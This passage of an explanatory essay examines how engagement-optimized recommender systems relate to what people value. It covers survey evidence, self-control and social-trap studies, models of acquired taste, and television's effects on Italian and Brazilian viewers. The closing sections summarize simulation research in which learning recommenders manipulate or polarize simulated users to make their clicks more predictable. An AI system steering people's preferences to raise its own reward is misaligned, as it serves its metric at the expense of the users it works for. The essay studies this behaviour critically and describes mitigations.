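|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
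| Anger readers felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness readers felt | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see similar tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see similar tweets, political only | −0.18 |

The engagement ranking increased anger much more than satisfaction. Among political tweets, it raised expressed anger by 0.75 standard deviations while choosing tweets that people wanted less. Across all topics, however, users slightly preferred the tweets it chose, so its predictions were some guide to what people wanted. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a chronological feed.

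Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. From the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, they kept the ten that scored highest on the question about wanting more. These tweets expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, than those in the engagement ranking. They were also less partisan and contained less political hostility.

The new feed was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards opponents. Ranking tweets by what people say they want can therefore give them a more pleasant feed that rarely challenges them. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, they greatly reduced hostility without adding more tweets from the reader's own side.

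The simulation chose from only about 20 tweets, roughly half of which the engagement ranking had already selected. A platform could search far more widely and might find civil posts from opponents that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall.

### Self-control and social pressure

In a 2020 experiment, Hunt Allcott and two other economists measured how much of their screen time people would rather avoid. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and tracked their phone use with an Android app. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) summarises the results for Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which it groups as social media.

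Some participants could set daily time limits on these apps, and the limits took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 89% used the feature, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks. People who never regretted their screen time would have little reason to pay to restrict it.

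The researchers separately paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and use fell by 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that part of their use had been habit. This does not show whether such habits become lasting changes in taste.

Combining these results in an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimated that people would use social media 31% less, or 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no problems with self-control. The effect varied widely, with self-control problems adding less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

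The 31% is a model's estimate, about twice the reduction the time limits actually produced. The researchers also guided participants through setting their limits, so the feature alone would probably have had a smaller effect. Paying people to use the apps less improved their overall well-being by a modest 0.09 standard deviations, while the time limits had no statistically significant effect.

A product can also be valuable to people who overuse it. The researchers valued the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year for American social media users, but they cite estimates that individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year to their users. On these figures, most people benefit from social media but would benefit more if they used it less.

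That conclusion depends on how researchers measure a platform's value. They usually ask how much money someone would need to give it up while everyone else keeps using it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) also asked more than 1,000 American college students about giving it up together. The researchers said they might carry out some of these choices with real money, which gave students a reason to answer honestly.

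| Four-week arrangement | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student leaves | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| The student leaves after others are asked to leave too | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participating students leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

These answers are consistent if being the only person left out is worse than being on the platform. Suppose a student values a campus without TikTok at $0 and a campus where everyone, including her, uses it at −$24. If she alone left, she would lose another $55 and end up at −$79. She therefore uses an app that she would pay to remove from campus, even if she has perfect self-control. A time limit would not solve her problem, and her hours on the app and loyalty to it would not show it.

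Among the students surveyed in *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), about 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users preferred a world without the platform. The most common reason these users gave for staying was fear of missing out. Only 5% of respondents preferred a world without map apps, which have no social side. This makes it less likely that the students were simply expressing a general dislike of phones.

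The size of the trap is uncertain. Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who did may have been unusually unhappy with social media. Students thought the mass Instagram deactivation had about a 45% chance of happening. Answers to a direct question also differed from the payment results. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, while 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer one without Instagram.

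Courts and regulators have begun to act against addictive design, but the law is far from settled. Thousands of US lawsuits accuse platforms of deliberately making their products addictive. Allcott and colleagues report that the first landmark decision, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, found Meta and Google liable in March 2026. State and federal lawmakers have also targeted particular features. The European Commission took the preliminary view in February 2026 that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations breached the Digital Services Act.

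### From social media to films and music

Most of this evidence comes from feeds of short items, where a person makes dozens of decisions in a few minutes. Someone choosing a two-hour film makes only one and has more time to think about it. The Quickflix study is the closest test for films, and its small effects suggest that impulse matters less for them. But Quickflix customers could choose only among discs they had picked in advance and already had at home. A streaming service offers thousands of films to choose from on the spot, which may make impulse matter more.

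A series that starts the next episode automatically is more like a feed. In the two-selves model, autoplay raises p, the chance that the viewer keeps watching without deciding to. She loses more from the extra viewing when W, the value of what she gives up, is high. W is high for a viewer who misses two hours of sleep before work but almost zero for someone who leaves a playlist running while she cooks, so music is less likely to cause this kind of regret, even if it plays for hours.

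Social pressure could affect films and music too. Some people probably watch a popular series such as *Squid Game* mainly to follow conversations at work. But a series ends after a few hours, and someone who skips it misses one topic of conversation. Many conversations happen on social networks, so a student who leaves Instagram may miss more, such as an invitation to a party. The dollar figures for TikTok and Instagram therefore shouldn't be applied to entertainment in general. Researchers could measure the social pressure to watch a hit series by offering groups of friends money to skip it, first individually and then together.

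### The case for behavioural data

Engagement data still have advantages over surveys, because almost every user produces them and people answering a survey may choose whatever sounds respectable. But the Twitter users did not simply give respectable answers, since the tweets they asked for contained about as much hostility towards political opponents as before.

Low response rates can distort surveys even if everyone who answers is honest. Suppose 1,000 people watch a video and 700 of them like it. If 1% of those 700 answer a survey and 4% of the other 300 do, the platform receives 7 good ratings and 12 bad ones. Only 37% of the ratings are good, although 70% of all viewers liked the video. Platforms can give more weight to groups that rarely respond, such as young men, but this corrects the error only if the young men who answer are like those who don't.

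Surveys can also impose one group's taste on another. Comedies, romances and horror films all scored low on the Quickflix scale, and films with high "should" scores were rented slightly less often. A service that ranked films by this scale would recommend war documentaries to people who wanted a comedy. The raters were Americans with an average age of 25, while the renters were Australian. Asking viewers after a film whether it was worth their time is fairer.

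These objections are good reasons not to replace engagement data with surveys, but weaker reasons to ignore surveys, because the two methods have different biases. Engagement data give too much weight to impulse, and surveys to the people who like answering them. When a video does well on both, a platform can be more confident that people value it.

### What platforms have learned from surveys

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model for short videos that predicts survey answers, as YouTube's does. Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. The model predicts how other viewers would answer, partly from the main system's predictions of engagement. Facebook then gives a modest boost to videos with high predicted scores and demotes those with low ones.

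The survey answers showed how poor Meta's earlier rules for identifying people's interests had been.

| | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Videos labelled a match that viewers agreed were a match | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| True matches that the system found | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| All videos classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |

Together, these figures imply that about 39% of the videos in the test really matched the viewer's interests, the same rate a random choice would have achieved. Of the videos the earlier rules chose as matches, only 48% were. Labelling every video a mismatch would have been correct about 61% of the time, slightly more often than those rules were.

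Meta then tested the new ranking on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.8%, while total engagement rose by 5.2%. The old ranking had therefore been missing videos that people both wanted and watched. Meta also reported that retention improved, but didn't say by how much.

Earlier evidence was more mixed. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) reported in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that several platforms had found at least one survey model whose predictions correlated with long-term retention. Other surveys showed no such link, and the result depended on how the question was worded and how retention was defined. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on the subject at the time.

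The wording matters because a video can match a viewer's interests without being worth her time. In the two-selves example, the viewer might give the ninth video about her favourite sport the top rating for relevance and still wish she had stopped after four. A survey about the whole session could pick up that regret. Cunningham and colleagues describe such surveys, including one in which YouTube asked people whether their home page had shown too many clickbait videos. But the platform can't work out from an answer about a whole session which video to demote.

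Companies also choose which survey signals to keep. Every use of its survey model that Meta described had improved retention. A signal that made people happier but led them to visit less often would have been harder to justify commercially, and outsiders might never hear about it. Published successes may therefore make value and engagement look more compatible than they are. To find out how often the two conflict, researchers would need to see the tests in which satisfaction rose and use fell.

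## Whether audiences' tastes follow what they are given

Surveys and engagement data measure what people like now, but not how they came to like it. People learn to enjoy many things, such as coffee, opera and detective novels, by trying them more than once. If taste depends on exposure, a company that chooses what people see today also influences what they will want later.

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of faces, some only once and others up to 25 times. People tended to prefer the ones they had seen most often, a pattern he called the mere exposure effect. Two years later, Daniel Berlyne found that simple patterns became less pleasant with repetition, while complex ones kept their appeal better. Researchers have since pooled 268 curves of liking plotted against exposure, taken from 81 articles, and found that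 overall liking rises with exposure and then falls. The fall appears for visual material but not for sounds. This poses a problem for theories about how people tire of music, though a laboratory session is much shorter than the months it takes listeners to tire of a hit.

In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that listening to music builds up a kind of capital that makes later listening more enjoyable. On this view, someone who comes to love Bach has the same underlying tastes as before but has become better at listening. Becker and Kevin Murphy developed the idea in a 1988 theory of addiction, which included beneficial addictions. A simple version is

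next week's appreciation = (1 − d)A + c

enjoyment per hour = q + bA

Here A is the appreciation a person has built up, c is the hours she listens this week, and d is the share of appreciation that fades each week. Enjoyment starts at q, and each unit of appreciation adds b to it.

Suppose a woman hears an hour of opera every week, with q and b both equal to 1 and d equal to 0.2. Her enjoyment is 1 in the first week, 2 in the second, 2.8 in the third and about 3.4 in the fourth, and it eventually approaches 6. If she could instead watch a comedy that gave her an enjoyment of 3, opera would be the worse choice for the first three weeks and the better one from the fourth.

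### Knight's model

In that formula, more listening always makes opera better, but most people have grown sick of a song they once loved. Samsun Knight's *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* describes a model he published in the Journal of Cultural Economics in 2026, in which enjoyment rises with familiarity and then falls. A platform that chooses what people hear may judge a style over too short a period to see a taste develop, or it may mistake the effects of its own past choices for the fixed quality of the music.

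A small example, with invented numbers and much simpler equations than a full model would need, shows how this works. A platform plays a listener either disco or hip-hop each year. Her familiarity with each style, F, halves every year, and then rises by 1 if the platform played it that year. Her enjoyment of whichever style she hears is

enjoyment = 2 + 8F(2 − F)

The listener's enjoyment of a style is 2 when her familiarity with it, F, is 0. It peaks at 10 when F is 1, then falls back towards 2 as F approaches 2. Disco and hip-hop are equally good, but she starts with a familiarity of 1 with disco and 0 with hip-hop.

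| Year | Familiarity, disco every year | Enjoyment | Style played if alternating | Familiarity | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 10.0 | Disco | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 8.0 | Hip-hop | 0.00 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 5.5 | Disco | 0.75 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 3.9 | Hip-hop | 0.50 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 3.0 | Disco | 0.69 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 1.97 | 2.5 | Hip-hop | 0.63 | 8.9 |
| Total | | 33 | | | 48 |

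A platform that plays whatever a listener will enjoy most this year always chooses disco, even if it predicts perfectly how familiarity changes her enjoyment, because stale disco is still worth slightly more to her than her first year of hip-hop. Alternating the two gives her far more enjoyment over six years, but the total doesn't pass that of constant disco until the fourth year. Knight notes that platforms usually run tests for weeks or months, while tastes in music develop over years.

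A longer test would not help a platform that treats each style's quality as fixed. By year six, the listener's enjoyment of disco has fallen to 2.5, and the platform concludes that disco was never very good. Any earlier one-year trial of hip-hop would have scored only 2, so the platform keeps playing disco and predicts her enjoyment almost exactly. If it stopped playing disco for a year, her enjoyment of it would return to about 10, but the platform has no reason to try this. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium because the platform's predictions are accurate only as long as it keeps making the same choices.

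In simulations reported in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), repeated exposure made users like what they saw, which raised engagement. A platform could easily take this rise as proof that its recommendations had improved, when in fact its users' tastes had changed.

Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, reports that a platform that treats each item's quality as fixed eventually stops trying anything new. It can also alternate between two poor choices. It plays a good item until the listener is sick of it, then plays a worse one just often enough to confirm that it is worse, without detecting that the listener would enjoy the good one again after a break.

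### Why mistakes can help

Prediction errors can break this pattern. Suppose the platform wrongly predicts that she will prefer hip-hop in year two, and plays it. Her enjoyment that year is only 2, but in year three she would enjoy hip-hop at 10 and disco at 9.5, so an accurate platform would now choose hip-hop. Her enjoyment over the six years is then 10, 2, 10, 8, 5.5 and 3.9, a total of about 39 instead of 33. By the end the platform is overplaying hip-hop, and only another mistake would bring disco back. With a mistake every third year, her enjoyment would average about 7.5 a year in the long run, compared with about 2 with no mistakes.

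These mistakes help because they always lead to a style she can learn to love. If the catalogue also contained eight styles she would never enjoy, and the platform chose at random from all ten, she would average only about 0.8 a year. Knight similarly finds that listeners do best with a moderate amount of prediction error, and that too much makes them worse off because the platform loses useful information about what they like.

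Random error is a crude way to get this benefit. Knight recommends that platforms deliberately rest overplayed styles and introduce new ones, and that they run longer tests. Platforms might also introduce new styles gradually. In the model in *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026), curiosity is greatest when the gap between what a person knows and what she is offered is moderate, and the best gap widens after she has recently tried more distant things. A disco fan might then accept hip-hop after trying funk, but a random jump straight to hip-hop would put her off.

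Knight checked his results with 1,000 simulation runs but no human listeners, so he tested his mathematics but not his assumptions about people. His conclusion depends heavily on how quickly people tire of a style and how long they take to appreciate a new one. If the listener in the example tired of disco very slowly, she would lose little from hearing it every year. Real listeners also skip songs, hear music at friends' houses and search for something different when they are bored, all of which would help them move on to other styles.

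Some evidence supports the assumption that people respond poorly to novelty at first. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025) reports that users in every group of its experiment were more likely to click on articles that were redundant and less diverse. But *Unknown pleasures* (2024), a study of responses to recommendations of unfamiliar Australian art music, found that people had "a surprising capacity to engage with the unfamiliar". Some valued the music for its emotional effect, others as an intellectual experience or for its usefulness in everyday life. People who agree to take part in a study of art music may be more adventurous than most, but the result suggests that novelty doesn't always need years to succeed.

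Knight's main example is hip-hop. DJ Kool Herc played his famous party in the Bronx in August 1973. Even after "Rapper's Delight" became a hit in 1979, black radio stations mostly avoided the genre, and it took about two decades to become the top-selling music in America. Knight suggests that a recommendation algorithm in 1978 would have tested hip-hop on disco and funk fans, measured low engagement and stopped recommending it.

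This illustrates the model well but is not evidence for it, because we can't test what would have happened if an algorithm had chosen what people heard in 1978. The human gatekeepers of the time also ignored hip-hop, and it spread without them. Herc's guests seem to have liked it immediately, so a personalised system might have found other teenagers like them instead of testing it on the average disco fan. Hip-hop is also an example that succeeded. Many other new sounds attracted few listeners in the 1970s, and we can't tell which of them people would have grown to love.

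In *The Shrinking Sweet Spot*, Di Matteo and Sacco (2026) apply similar ideas to whole countries, asking why some national music markets stay diverse while others settle on mostly formulaic songs. They treat taste as something people learn, partly from institutions and algorithms. If that is right, narrowing and preference shift can reinforce each other, because people who hear only a few styles never learn to enjoy the rest, which gives musicians less reason to make them.

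### What television did to its viewers

The best field evidence that what audiences are given changes them comes from television, because broadcasters reached some towns years before others. Silvio Berlusconi launched the Italian channel Canale 5 in 1980 and soon bought two rivals, forming the network now called Mediaset. It sold advertising and showed soap operas, cartoons, quiz shows and sport, with no news until 1991. About half of Italians could receive it clearly in 1985, and 98% could by the end of 1990. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2017), Durante, Pinotti and Tesei studied how a few extra years of this programming affected people.

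Richer areas tended to get a good signal first, so simply comparing towns would be misleading. The researchers used an engineering model to calculate each town's signal strength in 1985 and what it would have been without hills. They compared towns in the same small area that would have had similar signals on flat ground. If two towns are equally far from a transmitter and a ridge shields one of them, the ridge is unlikely to affect how people vote except through the signal.

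After these adjustments, signal strength was unrelated to how towns had voted from 1976 to 1992. It was still related to income and education, so the researchers controlled for both. A one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength raised the 1994 vote for Berlusconi's new party, Forza Italia, by 0.85 percentage points. The effect was similar in every election up to 2008. It disappeared in 2013, when towns with stronger signals gave about half a percentage point more to the Five Star Movement, an anti-establishment party led by the comedian Beppe Grillo.

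Surveys showed which people had changed. The groups in this table are those who watched the most television.

| Outcome | Group, by age in 1985 | Effect of a stronger signal | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeracy score | Under 10 | About a quarter of a standard deviation lower | Skill |
| Interested in politics | Under 10 | 12.8 points lower | Interest |
| Member of a voluntary association | Under 10 | 10 points lower | Behaviour |
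| Watches news mainly on Mediaset | 55 or over | 16.6 points higher | Behaviour, possibly taste |

The news result comes closest to showing a change in taste, since older viewers seem to have become attached to the network through its entertainment and then stayed for the news. But habit could also explain the result, as could better reception, since towns with a strong signal in 1985 may still have had a clearer picture in the 1990s. None of the surveys included a question about whether early viewers liked quiz shows or soap operas more than other Italians did.

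The vote is a behaviour, and a change in political beliefs doesn't seem to explain it. According to the American Economic Association's *Entertainment and the rise of populism* (2019), survey data showed no sign that Mediaset's viewers became more conservative. Durante and colleagues suggest that the younger group became more receptive to politicians who spoke simply, while the older group watched news biased towards Berlusconi.

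The estimated effect on votes is based on data from thousands of towns and is more reliable than the findings for particular age groups. The researchers made 21 estimates of how early exposure affected skills, civic life and news viewing at different ages. Four were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, while chance alone would produce about one. All four are for the age groups that watched most, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The researchers had no records of who watched Mediaset in the early 1980s, so they measured the effect of being able to watch it. The effect on people who did watch was probably larger.

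In Brazil, television may have changed how many children people had. Almost all of the country's *novelas*, soap operas that most of the population watched, came from one network, Rede Globo. In 115 of them, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one, while the average Brazilian woman in 1970 could expect to have almost six. The fictional families may have been small partly for practical reasons, since a plot about four or five families is hard to follow if each has six children.

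*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) compared areas before and after Globo's signal reached them, using other areas to allow for the national fall in births. According to figures from the paper quoted in Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), the signal reduced a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or about 5% of the average. This is similar to the effect of 1.6 more years of schooling. The signal could account for about 7% of the overall decline in fertility.

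Globo reached richer areas first, so the main worry is that births were already falling faster there. In their 2008 working paper, La Ferrara and colleagues found no decline in births before the signal arrived, after allowing for the national trend, and future access to Globo did not predict current births. The government also awarded broadcasting licences largely as political favours, which had little to do with local birth rates.

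It is harder to show that the novelas mattered, rather than television in general. The arrival of SBT, a rival network that relied on imported programmes, had no significant effect on births, and Globo's effect was strongest among women close in age to that year's main characters. These findings suggest that the novelas mattered, but SBT was less popular than Globo, so any effect it had would have been harder to detect.

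Women may have had fewer children because they wanted smaller families, came to believe that small families were normal, or felt freer to act on a wish they already had. The census recorded births but not attitudes, so it can't separate these explanations. Robert Jensen and Emily Oster came closer in India, where they surveyed women in 180 villages from 2001 to 2003. Cable television reached 21 of the villages during that time. Fertility fell in those villages too, and women there reported more independence and less preference for sons.

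Babies' names may be the best evidence of taste from Brazil, because choosing a name is free and depends largely on what parents like. The researchers checked whether the 20 most popular names for children born in each area in a given year included the name of a main character from a novela shown that year. This was true in 33% of areas with Globo's signal and 8.5% of areas without it. The second figure represents only four of 47 areas, but the gap is still unlikely to be due to chance.

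Programmes in both countries competed for viewers, but neither study tested whether optimizing for engagement caused the changes in viewers. Many Globo writers opposed the military dictatorship and used their plots to promote new social values. The studies show that years of popular entertainment can change people in ways its makers may not have planned, but not that viewers came to prefer the kind of programme they were given.

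### Direct evidence about taste

There is much less evidence that exposure changes which music or films people like. Ideally, researchers would randomly give people different music for a year, then let everyone choose freely and see whether their choices still differed. Most studies of streaming instead measure what people play while the service is still recommending things to them. The French survey of streaming users, which also asked what people liked, found no clear difference for music or films.

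Reusch, Bomnüter and Ellersdorfer (2026) surveyed 129 people aged 25 to 34 about how recommendations had expanded their musical taste. People who valued the recommender system more said it had expanded their taste more, while knowing about the algorithm made no meaningful difference. But people who had discovered music they loved would value the system more, so the survey can't show which came first.

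Experiments with paintings are more informative. James Cutting, a psychologist at Cornell University, briefly showed his students lesser-known Impressionist paintings during a course. Other students preferred the paintings that appeared most often in books, but by the end of the course his class did not. Aaron Meskin and his colleagues later used the same method with paintings by Thomas Kinkade, a popular painter of glowing cottages whose work critics dislike. Their students liked his paintings less the more often they saw them. Exposure may therefore help people notice what is good or bad in a work, which would limit a platform's ability to make people like whatever it supplied. But these were small studies of students looking at slides, and choosing what to listen to every day may be different.

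It is also difficult to tell whether a person has acquired a taste or discovered one. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) starts from the idea that people often need experience to find out what they value, and that companies influence what people find out by deciding which products they encounter together. A listener who loves the first jazz album she hears was probably always going to like jazz. One who dislikes ten albums and loves the eleventh may have learned to like jazz, or the eleventh may have been better or closer to her existing tastes. Playing her the first album again would help to show which.

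### Which preferences should count

If a platform changes someone's taste, we can still ask whether the change is good for her. Suppose a woman values an evening of string quartets at 2 and an evening of pop at 6. After a year's course in music, she values the quartets at 9 and pop still at 6. By her earlier preferences, choosing quartets over pop makes an evening worse by 4, but by her later preferences it makes the evening better by 3.

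Suppose a man values an evening of films at 7 and an evening of short clips at 2. After a year on an app that keeps showing him clips, he values films at 3 and clips at 8. Each evening of clips instead of films leaves him 5 points worse off by his earlier preferences and 5 points better off by his later ones.

Both changes would be improvements if only people's later preferences counted, but then a company could justify almost any product by getting people used to it. Counting only earlier preferences would imply that nobody can benefit from learning to like something new, and that hip-hop fans who disliked the music at first would have been better off never hearing it again.

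The music course is easier to defend, even without choosing between her earlier and later selves. She signed up because she wanted to change, and the course taught her to hear things in the music that she used to miss. She still enjoys pop as much as she did before, and her best available evening has risen from 6 to 9. The man did not ask to change. His best evening has risen only from 7 to 8, and films have lost most of their appeal for him.

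John Stuart Mill proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both which they prefer. The woman qualifies as a judge, but so does the man, who knows both films and clips and now chooses clips. Mill would probably reply that the man has lost the ability to appreciate films, but then someone has to decide who still has that ability, and people tend to think that those who share their tastes have it.

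Education in an art also has its critics. According to Harvard School of Public Health's *Taste and the End of Scarcity*, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in *Distinction* (1979) that good taste means having absorbed the codes of the powerful. A woman who loves quartets may love them partly because they make her feel cultured. Playing them when she is alone would be some evidence against this, though people can enjoy feeling cultured in private too.

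Later popularity also doesn't prove that a change in taste was an improvement. Leslie points out in *Notes on Acquired Taste* that "Impressionism" began as a mocking nickname, and that millions of people now enjoy Rothko and Pollock, some only after acquiring the taste. But people can also acquire a taste for harmful things, such as cigarettes.

Knight's model avoids this problem. A listener's familiarity changes, but how familiarity affects her enjoyment does not, so we can add up her enjoyment over the years without choosing between her earlier and later preferences. This is close to Stigler and Becker's view that she has only become better at listening. Knight's model works less well for the man with the app, because what he wants from an evening may have changed.

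A platform could reduce the problem by asking permission. It might offer to spend three months introducing a listener to jazz, let her stop at any time, and ask her afterwards whether she was glad she tried it. She can't fully know beforehand what it would be like to love jazz, but if she approves both before and after, there is little reason to object. If she approves only afterwards, it would be worth checking what she has stopped enjoying.

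In the television studies, this problem is much greater for family size than for numeracy. Almost anyone would consider weaker numeracy a loss, so it makes little difference which preferences count. But a woman who wanted five children before Globo arrived and two afterwards might be glad she changed her mind, or might later wish she had a larger family, and birth records can't show which.

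## Learning systems that raise engagement by changing the audience

The platform in Knight's model of taste does badly because it ignores how its own choices change the listener. A system that accounted for those changes could serve her better, but it could also change her in ways that mainly suit the platform. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that the best way for an algorithm to get more clicks is to change people until their clicks are easy to predict. He thought that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so algorithms push users towards extremes, and he listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

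Predictable users are worth more to a platform, even if they are no happier. Suppose a viewer wants comedy on half her evenings and drama on the other half. A service that suggests one programme a night, without knowing which she wants, gets a click half the time. If she came to want comedy every night, the service could get a click every time, even if she enjoyed her evenings no more than before.

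A system can learn to change its audience without anyone intending it. Suppose a platform shows a viewer one clip today and one tomorrow. She has a 50% chance of clicking on comedy and a 40% chance of clicking on celebrity gossip, but seeing gossip today raises her chance of clicking on gossip tomorrow to 80%.

| Clips shown | Expected clicks today | Expected clicks tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
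| Comedy both days | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Gossip both days | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A recommender that maximizes today's clicks shows comedy on both days. One that maximizes total clicks over the two days shows gossip, which gets 0.1 fewer clicks today but 0.3 more tomorrow. Reinforcement learning can find this strategy by trying both sequences on many viewers and repeating the one that earns more clicks.

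The same figures could describe a listener who learns to love jazz, so they don't show whether a change in taste is good for the person. They also don't show that anyone's taste has changed, since someone may click on gossip tomorrow only to find out how today's story ends.

Russell's argument is therefore mathematically sound if three conditions hold. Recommendations must affect what people click later, the system must be rewarded for those later clicks, and its training must be good enough to find the connection. Only evidence about real people can show whether their tastes move far enough to increase this reward, and whether extreme opinions are the ones that increase it.

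### Three simulations

A system can also raise its success rate by changing who its users are. Suppose 60 of a site's 100 readers click on a suggested article 90% of the time, and the other 40 do so 40% of the time. If those 40 get bored and leave, the click-through rate rises from 70% to 90%, though nobody's taste has changed. A company that tracked only this rate would think the site had improved, even though it now gets 54 clicks per round of suggestions instead of 70.

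Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, simulated a news site where seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. A small neural network learned to predict what each visitor would click. Its training did not reward later clicks, so it had no obvious incentive to change its audience.

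The researchers then added population-based training, running 20 copies of the system side by side and replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best every ten steps. A copy was more likely to be kept if its users had become easier to predict, so this selection favoured changes in the audience that the ordinary training did not reward.

With selection, predictions became accurate sooner, and users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. When Krueger and colleagues compared systems of equal accuracy, selection led to more change only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker systems couldn't exploit the effect. They also tried moving the copies between groups of users, so that no copy would benefit from the users it had changed. This worked in two very simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

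A company could make the same mistake by accident. If it tries several short-term recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement, it selects for effects that take up to a month to appear.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studied a system that plans ahead. It recommended 30 political articles in a row to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Under the simulation's rules, an article from the opposing side made users with a political leaning more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this rule on evidence that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarized.

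One simulated user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Showing the user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one therefore loses 0.3 clicks on average. With 15 recommendations left, all of them left-wing, total clicks still rise if the right-wing article raises the user's later click rate by more than two percentage points.

The system learned a strategy of this kind. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their interests and most of the second quarter showing them right-wing articles. It then showed them mainly left-wing articles, which they had become more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users and gave centrists what they already liked.

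The strategy, however, earned only about as much reward as a simple rule that chose sources at random for the first ten articles, then stayed with whichever had the best click rate. Some of the rule's random choices would have polarized users too, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much the manipulation added. But it suggests that a platform could give up the deliberate strategy without losing much reward.

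Kasirzadeh and Evans also proposed a way to tell manipulation from a side effect. A system exploits "user tampering" if it would have made different recommendations had those recommendations not affected users' later preferences. A recommender that shows extreme videos only because they get immediate clicks doesn't meet this definition, even if the videos change viewers' preferences.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to prevent recommenders from changing users' preferences. Their simulated users gradually adopted preferences that were easier for the recommender to satisfy, and users with certain tastes behaved more predictably. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users strongly towards one set of tastes, while one trained for short-term engagement pushed them the same way, but less.

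The researchers then rewarded the long-term recommender not only for current engagement but also for recommending items that users would have valued under their initial preferences and under their "natural" preferences. They defined natural preferences as those users would have developed if they had received random recommendations.

| Score | Short-term recommender | Long-term recommender | Long-term with added rewards |
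|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Value by initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Value by natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement, but from items that users would originally have considered worthless. The new version did far better on both other measures. Its engagement was about 30% lower, a loss that Carroll and colleagues called slight but that most companies wouldn't accept voluntarily. The method would also discourage welcome changes in taste, such as a new love of jazz that random recommendations wouldn't have produced.

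A real platform can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers trained a model to infer them from what users had seen and chosen. The model could then predict how preferences would change under a recommender that nobody had used yet. It overestimated the total score of an ordinary long-term recommender trained on simulated choices, giving 7.2 when the true figure was 3.4, but still ranked that recommender well below the modified one. If such a model worked as well on real people, a company could use it to compare recommenders before releasing them.

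### Why a short horizon is not a complete solution

Making recommenders short-sighted would stop them from planning to change people, but it would cause other problems, such as favoring clickbait. Suppose the platform could also show the viewer a clip with a misleading title. She would click on it 70% of the time today, but she would then trust the platform less and click only 20% of the time tomorrow. The expected total of 0.9 clicks is the lowest of the three options, but a recommender that considers only today's clicks would choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, according to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024).

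Systems that optimize for short-term engagement can also intensify users' tastes as a side effect. In a model by researchers at Facebook, users' tastes shift slightly towards recommendations they like, and the recommender responds with more of the same. Even a small initial preference then keeps growing.

They also ran an experiment on a real video service, ranking videos with borderline nudity lower for people who had consistently seen a lot of them. Overall engagement rose by 2%, so the service had apparently been showing these people more of the videos than was good even for engagement. But the experiment measured behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the earlier recommendations had changed what people liked.

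### Which preferences should a system serve?

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues tested the idea that clicks may be a poor goal and that a system serving people's real preferences would be safe. They assumed that the system had exact information about what a person wants at every stage, including how its own actions would change those wants.

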